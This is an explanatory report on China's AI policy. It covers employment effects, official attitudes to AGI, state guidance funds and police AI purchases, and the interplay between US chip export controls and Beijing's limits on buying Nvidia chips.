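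Young people have trouble finding work. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, but the official rate for 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18.9 percent that August, when new graduates were looking for jobs. A country can have both a labor shortage and jobless graduates if the vacancies are in care homes and the graduates trained for office work. The State Council's employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), published in June, identifies a mismatch between workers and jobs as the main problem to solve. The government plans to train a million young people and offer a million trainee positions. It will also use graduates' success in finding work to decide which universities and courses get money and places.

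### How much of the gap AI could fill

The loss of workers can be roughly compared with what AI might add to growth. In standard growth accounting, a change in the number of workers affects output in proportion to labour's share of national income. If that share is 0.55, a 0.8 percent fall in the workforce lowers annual growth by 0.44 percentage points (0.8 × 0.55).

In May 2025, The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* reported on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study which estimated that AI could make China's economy 3.5 percent larger after ten years, or about 0.34 points a year if spread evenly. At that rate, AI would make up for a little over three-quarters of the loss. Offsetting all of it would take about 4.5 percent over the decade.

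The 0.8 percent figure may be too low, because it covers everyone of working age, including students and others without jobs, and the number of people at work could be falling faster. According to the Five-Year Plan, output grew 5 percent in 2025 and output per worker grew 6.1 percent, so the number of workers must have fallen by about 1 percent. That raises the annual loss of growth to about 0.57 percentage points, of which AI would offset 60 percent. The assumption about labour's share matters less, since any share between 0.5 and 0.6 puts the original estimate of the loss between 0.40 and 0.48 points.

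The IMF's estimate of 3.5 percent is the least certain part of the calculation. It may be too low, because AI models have improved a great deal since spring 2025, or too high, if businesses are slow to change how they work. The study estimated a larger gain for the United States, 5.6 percent, mainly because services make up more of its economy. Even if Chinese factories adopt AI quickly, manufacturing alone can add only a limited amount to the total, so China's huge lead in factory robots contributes less to its overall growth than one might expect.

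The calculation also leaves out other ways of coping with a smaller workforce, such as later retirement, better schooling and people moving from farms to more productive jobs in cities. It assumes that somebody will buy the extra output. The Five-Year Plan describes strong supply and weak demand, and a factory that cannot sell what it already makes gains little from being able to make more. Even so, the comparison supports the government's claim that AI can help an ageing economy. It gives much less support to the hope of "revolutionary" gains, because 0.34 percentage points is a small part of a growth rate near 5 percent.

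### Automation and jobs

The June employment plan shows where these aims conflict. The State Council tells officials to deepen AI Plus and use AI to create jobs, but it also makes avoiding mass unemployment a minimum requirement. In the translation used by Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026), officials should "exercise caution in rolling out policies with obvious contractionary effects on employment". They must also consider the effect on jobs when they approve large investments. Ouyang Jun, a professor Caixin quotes, calls this a "very significant signal" but expects tension with other policies.

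The State Council's AI Plus text calls for agents throughout software, finance, law and logistics. Its employment plan calls for software, logistics and some kinds of finance to attract more skilled workers. Both could happen if AI makes these businesses so productive that they expand and hire. But agents can also do the work that companies used to give to new graduates, the people the State Council most wants to help through the employment plan.

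The State Council counts on ride-hailing, food delivery and online freight to provide new kinds of work. Meanwhile, driverless taxis have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, as Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California notes in the DigiChina collection.

The State Council asks for AI in dangerous and understaffed jobs, and in principle it could be used only where workers are scarce. But today's models are much better at office work than at lifting a frail patient out of bed. Unless robots improve quickly, AI will probably replace workers first in occupations that already have too many applicants.

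Officials have clearer targets for adopting AI than for creating jobs. The previous employment plan required 55 million new urban jobs over five years, but the new one contains no such number. Xinhua's *China targets stable employment, enhanced social security in next five years* (2026) reported in July that the labour ministry aims for jobs on a "considerable scale" and for the re-employment of 25 million people. The government still wants to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 percent, and the 2025 average of 5.2 percent was already close to that limit.

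Unemployment could stay below that ceiling even if many people lost permanent jobs to AI, because a programmer who loses such a job and starts delivering meals still counts as employed. According to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*, about 320 million people, nearly half the workforce, will do flexible work such as deliveries this year. The State Council has ordered better monitoring of AI's effects, and Bloomberg reported that officials intend to look at electricity use and mobile payments as well as social-insurance records. The Next Web says most of this is still a promise to study and explore.

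Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers some disruption inevitable. His *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* recommends a better welfare system and changes to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence. Unlike monitoring, these reforms would support people who lose their jobs. They would also help with weak demand, because people who expect such support can save less. Without the reforms, AI could raise output while making workers more reluctant to spend.

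The Communist Party sees mass unemployment as a threat to social stability, so officials would probably slow automation if unemployment rose suddenly. A gradual decline in graduates' job prospects would be easier for them to overlook.

### How far to trust public plans

A government has reasons to emphasise hospitals in a public document and say little about weapons, so the absence of a military programme from such texts is poor evidence that none exists. The AI Plus text mentions using AI to maintain and "shape" national security but does not explain what that involves.

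Officials and companies still act on the public plans, as Chongqing's adoption target shows, so the plans are more than propaganda. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina collection that the state uses purchasing and subsidies to make its priorities profitable, and seldom tells companies which models to build. Companies often adjust before anyone requires them to. Ministries would also find it hard to direct a whole economy towards public goals if the leadership secretly cared only about other ones. The plans are therefore fairly good evidence that China's leaders want AI throughout the economy, and weaker evidence about what else they want.

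Domestic strength is also hard to separate from international power. The Five-Year Plan's goals for 2035 list economic, technological and defence capabilities in the same sentence as international influence. A more productive economy can pay for a larger military, and a chip industry that supplies hospitals can also supply the armed forces. Chorzempa sees "striking similarities" between the Five-Year Plan and Trump's AI Action Plan, because both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its progress. He thinks they differ most over the role of the state.

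China may also be concentrating on practical uses partly out of weakness. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China was behind in basic theory and key technologies and "must face up to the gap". The following month Tang Jie of Tsinghua University argued in *Qiushi*, the party's main journal, that China should follow American advances closely and turn them into cheaper applications sooner. A country short of chips would find that strategy attractive whatever its ultimate aims, and might abandon it if the shortage ended.

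The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests that China's leaders treat technology as a source of growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 partly fits this pattern. Chinese models had come much closer to the frontier, and Xi called for new AI laws, risk monitoring and emergency procedures. But in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that he also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. Xi talked more about regulation than before, but he did not announce a drive for AGI.

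### AGI in the official texts

National policy documents rarely mention AGI. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) found only one passing reference in the 2017 plan, in a line about mathematical models and theories. Xi did not mention AGI in the published account of the April 2025 Politburo meeting. Johanna Costigan, who edited the first DigiChina collection, says the Five-Year Plan's closest reference to AGI is its promise to explore paths to general AI. But the plan also lists "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its research projects.

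The Chinese term makes these references hard to interpret. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system with many uses. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and the party newspaper *People's Daily* later contrasted it with AI designed for one specific task. Kyle Chan takes this as a sign that officials mean something more modest than Americans mean by AGI. But the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise in a human-like way, which is close to the American meaning. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that the right translation depends on context.

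Chan gives three reasons why AGI does not preoccupy Chinese policymakers. They are unsure that current methods will lead to AGI soon, they doubt that the first country to build it would gain an insurmountable lead, and they regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke similarly report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one.

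Chan also looks at Beijing's actions. In February 2026 it was limiting imports of Nvidia chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, leaving private data centres with their owners, and encouraging companies to publish their models. A government in a hurry to build AGI would instead import as many of the chips as it could, take over the data centres to pool their computing power, and keep its best models secret. Beijing's actions are better evidence than the wording of its plans because each has a downside. Limiting imports, for instance, leaves Chinese developers with less computing power.

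Other specialists think this misreads Beijing. An article in The Wire China calls it a "misconception" to infer from the focus on economic uses that China is "not AGI-pilled". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government is combining AGI research with diffusion. Part of its evidence is a statement by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, that AGI is certain and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have also said they are aiming for AGI. Such statements show what executives want and that the government lets them say so, but not that the government has adopted their goal.

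State-backed research is stronger evidence against Chan. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a state-run laboratory dedicated to AGI, and Chongqing has a similar institute. In April 2025 Shanghai's government offered money for AGI research that used new AI architectures, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes further AGI initiatives in Wuhan. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, said that if China merely followed the American path, "we will always remain followers". The instruction in AI Plus to explore several technical paths is consistent with that view, although it does not mention AGI.

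Chan's indicators could miss an effort of this kind. Imports of Nvidia chips and control of data centres would reveal an attempt to copy the American method of training ever-larger models, but a laboratory working on brain-inspired AI might need far less computing power. Chan mentions several of these institutes to show that Beijing is not hiding its interest. That is a good argument against the existence of a secret crash programme, but it also means that parts of the Chinese state are openly pursuing AGI.

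The evidence therefore supports Chan on urgency, since nothing in the national texts suggests that China's leaders expect AGI soon or have reorganised the economy to reach it first. They are still paying for research into several possible routes to AGI, although most of the official effort goes into using the AI that already exists. They could spend more if one of those routes began to work. The Five-Year Plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". If the government built one and reserved it for a single laboratory, instead of renting it out to hospitals and factories, that would be a clear sign that its priorities had changed.

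## Where Chinese AI money goes: industry, policing and frontier models

Most of the Chinese AI money that outsiders can trace goes to companies in industries that Beijing has named as priorities, which fits the official emphasis on growth. Police forces spend far less, but their purchases serve a separate aim, political control, and have helped some AI companies grow. Frontier models are the newest large expense. DeepSeek held its first funding round only in June 2026, and state-backed institutions are now among its investors.

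### From a target in Beijing to a company's account

Humanoid robots are a good example of how the money moves. In November 2023 China's industry ministry published guidelines that called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon wrote their own robot plans and set up funds to pay for them, and private investors followed. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese startups in robotics and similar "embodied" AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. More than 150 manufacturers had entered the market within two years of the guidelines.

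Local officials do much of this work. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's public money for science and technology in 2022, according to *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025). Officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on results that their superiors can measure. Officials in neighbouring cities therefore each want a robot factory or a data centre to show before their next review. CSIS estimates that 80 percent of the competition for government support takes place at the local level.

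Their main tool is the government guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into favoured industries. The city of Hefei alone runs twelve. State-owned companies and banks often invest in these funds as partners, and banks also lend to technology companies directly. Even Moutai, a liquor maker controlled by Guizhou province, has set up two funds for chips and biotechnology.

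The money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company. A national fund may invest in a regional fund, which invests in a smaller fund run by a private venture capitalist, who chooses the company. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) followed the shareholdings of 1,863 government funds through four such layers and found that 73 percent of the money went to other funds first.

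Private investors watch where the state invests. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the same research, reports that 71 percent of AI companies with both government and private funding received the government money first. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a company directly than when state money had come through another fund. Investors therefore seem to care less about the cash than about the government's choice of company, which signals that the company suits its plans.

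The research also found that government funds chose AI companies that had produced less software than those chosen by private funds, but that the government-backed companies' output grew faster afterwards. This complicates the idea that officials simply waste money on favourites, but it doesn't prove that they are good at spotting talent. State investors may bring contracts and permits that would help almost any company, and a count of software products is weak evidence of demand for them.

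The state has become more important partly because other investors have left. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023. Tension with the United States drove out many foreign investors, and new Chinese financial rules cut off much of the private money at home. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that by 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to the private-equity funds tracked by one data company, up from just under 79 percent in 2021.

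### What the big numbers count

Estimates of Chinese AI spending range from a few billion dollars to more than a trillion, mainly because they count different things. Companies' own budgets are a large part of the total. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast by researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University that the big technology companies and the three state telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, 58 percent more than the year before.

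| Sum | What it counts | What to watch for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Capital committed to 2,178 guidance funds by the end of 2024 | Covers all industries and some infrastructure; investors had not paid in all of it | Wang |
| $912 billion | Capital of 1,863 government venture funds by mid-2023 | 23 percent of their investment went to AI firms, broadly defined | Beraja and colleagues |
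| 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | National venture capital guidance fund, launched in 2025 | Also covers chips, quantum technology and drugs | Wang |
| 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | National AI Industry Investment Fund, launched in January 2025 | To be spent over several years | Wang |
| 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) | Expected AI investment by large technology and telecoms companies in 2025 | A forecast, for a single year | China Banking News |

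The trillion-dollar figure is the least useful for judging AI. Applying the 23 percent share to the $912 billion gives about $210 billion over roughly a decade, and even that is probably too high. The researchers counted 1.4 million companies as AI firms based on their official registration records. The industry ministry counts just over 6,600, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). Many of the 1.4 million presumably mention AI in their paperwork but do little AI work.

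The national AI fund is the clearest case of central government money meant for AI, and it is small. The companies in Zhang's forecast planned to invest about eight times as much in one year as the fund has for its entire term. Outsiders know little about how the fund spends its money. A ministry official said in October 2026 that it had backed a batch of good projects, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) noted that he named neither the companies nor the amounts. TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported one known case, in which the fund took part in a 1.4 billion yuan deal for Kling, which makes AI video.

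Beijing's influence is larger than its own AI funds suggest, because its choices also steer local and private money. The 100-billion-yuan guidance fund is supposed to attract a trillion yuan from other investors. But those investors will have their own aims, so the total is a poor measure of what China's leaders want.

### Where the chain breaks

The same incentives that bring in money quickly also steer it into similar projects. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called the competition among them a serious waste of resources, especially computing power. Developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent, which helped customers but left many companies unable to cover their costs. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered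 in the past two years.

Data centres had similar trouble. The government had planned to send heavy computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity, but many of the more than 500 data centre projects that localities proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside the west. Many of the centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. This happened despite China's shortage of advanced chips, probably because officials approved buildings before anybody had found customers for them, and because a half-empty centre with ordinary chips is little use to a company training a frontier model.

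National guidance funds may have 15 or 20 years to earn a return, but the officials and fund managers below them want results in three to five. Local funds often require a company to reinvest in the area, so it may build a local office or factory that it doesn't need. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. The founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of these deals. Founders who cannot pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors, which gives them good reason to avoid research that could take ten years.

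Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known argument that all this will defeat AI Plus. In September 2025, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) compared the programme with Internet Plus, an earlier campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. In the mid-2010s, mobile payments and food-delivery apps already worked, and companies mainly needed money to find users. AI needs more adaptation. Before a hospital can use a chatbot, for example, somebody has to fit the system to its records, its staff and the law, which may take years.

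Singer thought that work lacked funding. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and the $4.7 billion raised in the second quarter of 2025 was the lowest in a decade. Local governments were too deep in debt to make up the difference.

The point about money quickly went out of date. By June 2026 DeepSeek had raised $7.4 billion in a single round, more than the whole sector raised in the bad quarter Singer described. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) counted 381 Chinese unicorns, private companies worth over $1 billion. But the argument about patience still looks right. A fund that wants its money back in three years can profit from a famous model developer or a robot maker about to list its shares, but it has much less reason to pay for three years of work on a county hospital's records system.

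Because AI-enabled phones and cars count towards the 90 percent target, China could reach it while hospitals and small factories still used AI for little more than writing reports. A better test of Singer's argument would be whether output per worker rises in the places that adopt AI.

Wang thinks critics who see only a bubble overlook the benefits of competition. Investors lose money, but competition spreads the technology, and the survivors are strong enough to sell abroad. About 500 electric-car ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 closed after subsidies began to fall in 2020. BYD, one of the survivors, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025.

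The comparison with cars is helpful up to a point. A carmaker that survives a price war gets paid for every car it sells, but when a developer publishes its model's weights, other companies can run the model for customers without paying the developer. Chinese AI companies could therefore win a large share of the world's users and still earn too little to pay for the next model. Success in cars was also expensive, with the industry's total profits falling by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS.

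Corruption is another problem. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* acknowledges that it was widespread in the state chip funds that preceded the national AI fund, but argues that critics who cite those funds overlook a recent change in strategy. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI fund is doing better, because so few of its investments are public. Beijing recognises that duplication is a problem. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and planners have tightened approval for data centres. But local officials are still promoted for growth, so they have little reason to leave a fashionable industry to other cities.

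### Police purchases and political control

The Chinese state spends on AI partly for economic growth and partly because the Communist Party wants to find discontent before it turns into organised opposition. That second aim is much older than today's AI. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces it to the shocks of 1989, when the party nearly lost power, and of the Soviet collapse. Police began putting up cameras across the country in the 1990s, and the Great Firewall, a system of internet filters, followed.

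Chinese authorities have taken AI policing furthest in Xinjiang, in the far west. Police there combined facial recognition, phone tracking and mass collection of biometric data, and used software to pick out supposed extremists for prison, indoctrination or closer surveillance. By some estimates, the authorities have detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han residents.

The most careful evidence on police spending elsewhere comes from *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). It examines whether police buy facial recognition because of unrest, whether the technology prevents further unrest, and whether the sales help the companies that make it. The economists took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events reported in the world's news. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts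 from 2013 to 2019 and with the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered.

Police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

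A simple comparison could still mislead, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that the weather could predict. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether others join in, and a thunderstorm is unlikely to change a police technology budget in any other way. The unrest predicted by the weather was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

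It is harder to measure whether the technology works, because police buy most of it in places that already have unrest. The researchers therefore looked at how much unrest followed when the weather made it more likely. Such weather had about a quarter less effect where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as much effect where they had also bought many cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

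This is the least secure of the findings. In one version of the test, the effect of facial recognition alone just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the researchers allow for differences in population. GDELT also counts only events that reach the news. The researchers argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats. But if police who buy better technology also become better at keeping unrest out of the news, less reporting would explain some of the apparent drop in unrest.

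After its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI company released about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The company also became three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among all the companies. They found no sign that other AI firms lost out.

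Access to data is probably one reason police contracts help companies develop commercial products. A system trained to recognise faces in police video can also recognise a shop's customers. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras and places with few. Both kinds of contract bring money and official connections, but contracts in places with many cameras give the supplier far more video of faces. Companies with these contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with contracts in places with few cameras.

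The economists call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens an authoritarian government and the government's purchases improve AI. They do not claim that repression is the main source of China's AI industry, and the sums suggest it is not. Their later paper on government funds estimates government purchases of AI for all purposes at $5.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the large technology and telecoms companies expected to invest in 2025.

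The contracts also end in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Video of faces does little to improve a language model, so police contracts probably help DeepSeek much less than they helped the makers of facial recognition. The police could gain more from language models than they contribute to them, because the models can read and sort huge numbers of messages.

Newer evidence on surveillance is less exact. Bequelin describes officials dividing neighbourhoods into small blocks and watching them through cameras, police databases and residents' committees. The authorities can combine these records with shopping and social media data for people on police watch lists. He argues that the authorities have moved from punishing people after the event to monitoring them constantly. His essay draws on history and other scholars' research and does not measure how well the newer systems work. The best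 way to find out would be to repeat the economists' test for the years since 2020, which nobody has yet done.

Censorship affects AI developers more directly. Chinese companies have to filter answers to comply with the rules on "core socialist values", which takes effort that foreign competitors can spend on something else. Bequelin thinks the party has never wanted total censorship, partly because Chinese scientists need some openness to catch up with the rest of the world.

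The government seems most clearly to want political control for its own sake when it pursues control at the expense of growth. In 2020 officials stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from selling shares, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for five years. In 2021 they fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and forced the ride-hailing company Didi to give up its New York listing. Some of this was ordinary competition and data-security policy, but a government that cared only about growth would probably have stopped sooner, because the measures frightened private investors. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, although foreign withdrawals and new financial rules also contributed.

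### What the frontier companies say and spend

The companies that build China's best models talk much more about AGI than the government does. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still committed to AGI. By leading the June funding round himself, Liang kept control of the company, so later investors will find it hard to push him towards quicker profits.

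The heads of Alibaba and Moonshot have made similar statements, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is also pursuing AGI. Its co-founder Tang Jie is the professor who advised readers of *Qiushi* to turn American advances into cheap applications. The two positions are compatible because a company can sell applications now to fund more ambitious research later.

Talk of AGI also helps companies attract researchers and raise their valuations. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it profits if customers expect AI to need much more of it. Liang is more convincing than the others because he paid for DeepSeek's research for years without outside investors.

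The government's priorities may still be different. According to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), an expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025 that the largest companies are pursuing AGI, but that the idea drives neither party policy nor the investments of most entrepreneurs and local governments. This is one unnamed person's opinion, relayed by an American campaigner who wants the two countries to cooperate, but it matches the pattern of public spending, much of which has gone to robots and factories.

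Chinese frontier companies have far less to spend than American ones, although the size of the gap depends on the measure. The American lead is 23 to one in private investment, about ten to one in the leading AI firms' revenue and about seven to one in compute added since 2022. Compute is the best of the three measures of effort at the frontier because it includes the chips that companies such as Google and Alibaba buy with their own profits. However, it also reflects American limits on what Chinese companies may buy.

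American companies can also raise money more easily. CSIS found that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi had a combined market value of $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla alone. CSIS argues that this is partly due to China's industrial policy, because subsidies attract competitors and reduce profits. Investors are also cautious because support can end abruptly. About a third of subsidised industries receive it for only one year.

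DeepSeek's recent fundraising shows how fast investment in Chinese AI developers is changing. Its second round, in October 2026, raised nearly $16 billion from leading technology investors and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Together with the June round, DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in five months, almost twice the $12.4 billion of private AI investment that Stanford's 2026 index recorded for all of China. Other developers are growing too. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes a cluster of model developers in the capital, close to the officials who decide policy.

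State investors now own part of DeepSeek, whose founder openly wants to build AGI. This is a change from paying for small research institutes, and weakens the claim that Beijing spends only on practical uses. But the investors may simply want a share of a valuable company, or some influence over it. DeepSeek also makes the cheap open-weight models that AI Plus needs.

### Scarce chips and hidden projects

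There is no public sign that the state has pooled China's computing power for a national AGI project, and the way data centres have developed suggests it has not. Hundreds of localities proposed their own, and many stand half empty. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, is building a large one for itself at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). If Beijing were gathering chips for a single laboratory, it would have little reason to let DeepSeek build separately while so much capacity went unused.

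Low spending on frontier models is weaker evidence of modest aims, because a company that cannot buy the chips it wants will spend less than it would like. Williams quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were.

One way to separate the two is to look at what a company does when it can expand. DeepSeek made computing power its top priority for the October money, and during the negotiations it doubled its target from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan. This suggests that the company had been held back, and that Liang's remark is out of date because both money and chips now limit DeepSeek. The test is harder to apply to the government, which chose to create some of the shortage by limiting Nvidia imports.

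Most of these figures would not include secret military projects, because the studies of guidance funds rely on company registrations and published deals, and the police study uses contracts that the finance ministry makes public. An army laboratory also would not need its own fund, since it could use the models that private companies publish and pay only to adapt them.

The supply of chips roughly limits how large a secret programme could be. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of new compute comes from customs and production data, so it should include chips that went to the armed forces, except any smuggled in undetected. A secret programme would have to share that supply with Alibaba, DeepSeek and everyone else. It could still be large enough to matter for weapons or hacking. To rival the largest American developers, it would probably have to take so many chips from Chinese companies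 that their models would suffer, but through most of 2026 those models stayed only several months behind the American frontier.

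## How American chip controls and Chinese self-reliance feed each other

China is short of advanced AI chips partly because Washington restricts sales and partly because Beijing restricts purchases. The two policies have developed together since October 2022. Washington's limits on which chips American companies may sell leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they want, so Beijing pays for substitutes, above all from Huawei, and the developers learn to do more with the chips they have. When a Chinese company then releases a phone or a model that the controls seemed to rule out, American officials conclude that the controls have gaps and tighten the rules.

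Each step makes sense to the government that takes it, as in other security dilemmas. But the cycle still depends on the choices governments make. Washington has loosened its rules on chip sales twice, and both times Beijing held its own companies back from buying.

### From the first ban to the H20

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, blocked Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. Officials identified those chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials relied too much on this measure. Chipmakers could lower or understate the interconnect speed without weakening the rest of the chip, and developers could make up for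 weaker chips by using more of them. Nvidia soon offered China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In September 2023, Huawei's new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, was found to contain a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes, and Washington had set the threshold for its controls at 14 to 16 nanometres. The following month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which stopped Nvidia from selling its H800 chip to China. American officials were reportedly working on the update before the phone appeared, so it is hard to say how much the phone influenced them. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the new rules as a bet that time was on America's side, even as China hurried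 to replace American technology.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that fitted the new limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for chip sales across most of the world and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

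Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then agreed in July to let them resume. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they did so in exchange for China restarting shipments of materials that American industry needed. China had restricted those shipments with export controls of its own. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025. The American ban covered most of that quarter, but when sales became legal again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying.

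### Why so few H200s reached China

In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and the decision became a rule in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but it would now decide case by case for those below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Among other conditions, the seller must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips (Federal Register, 2026).

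Six months later, in July, senior Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Under the system described in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a company had to tell Chinese officials how many H200s it wanted and why. Officials were considering a total of under 200,000 for the whole country. That was less than half of what the companies had requested, according to Zafar (2026) in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*. If both reports are right, the companies had asked for more than 400,000.

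Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no Chinese revenue from data-centre computing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

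Beijing wants to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers and says it worries about the security of American chips. It also has reason to doubt that Washington will keep selling them. In 2026 the Chinese government turned away many American chips, which weakens an argument on each side of the American debate. Supporters of sales, including Nvidia, say that exports keep Chinese AI dependent on American technology, but this only works if Beijing lets the chips in. Supporters of controls tend to assume that China will take every good chip it can get.

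### The rule on rented computing

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet, for example from a Singaporean company's data centre in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance". In mid-2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement covered chips for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement was harder to apply to a foreign owner that only rented chips to Chinese customers.

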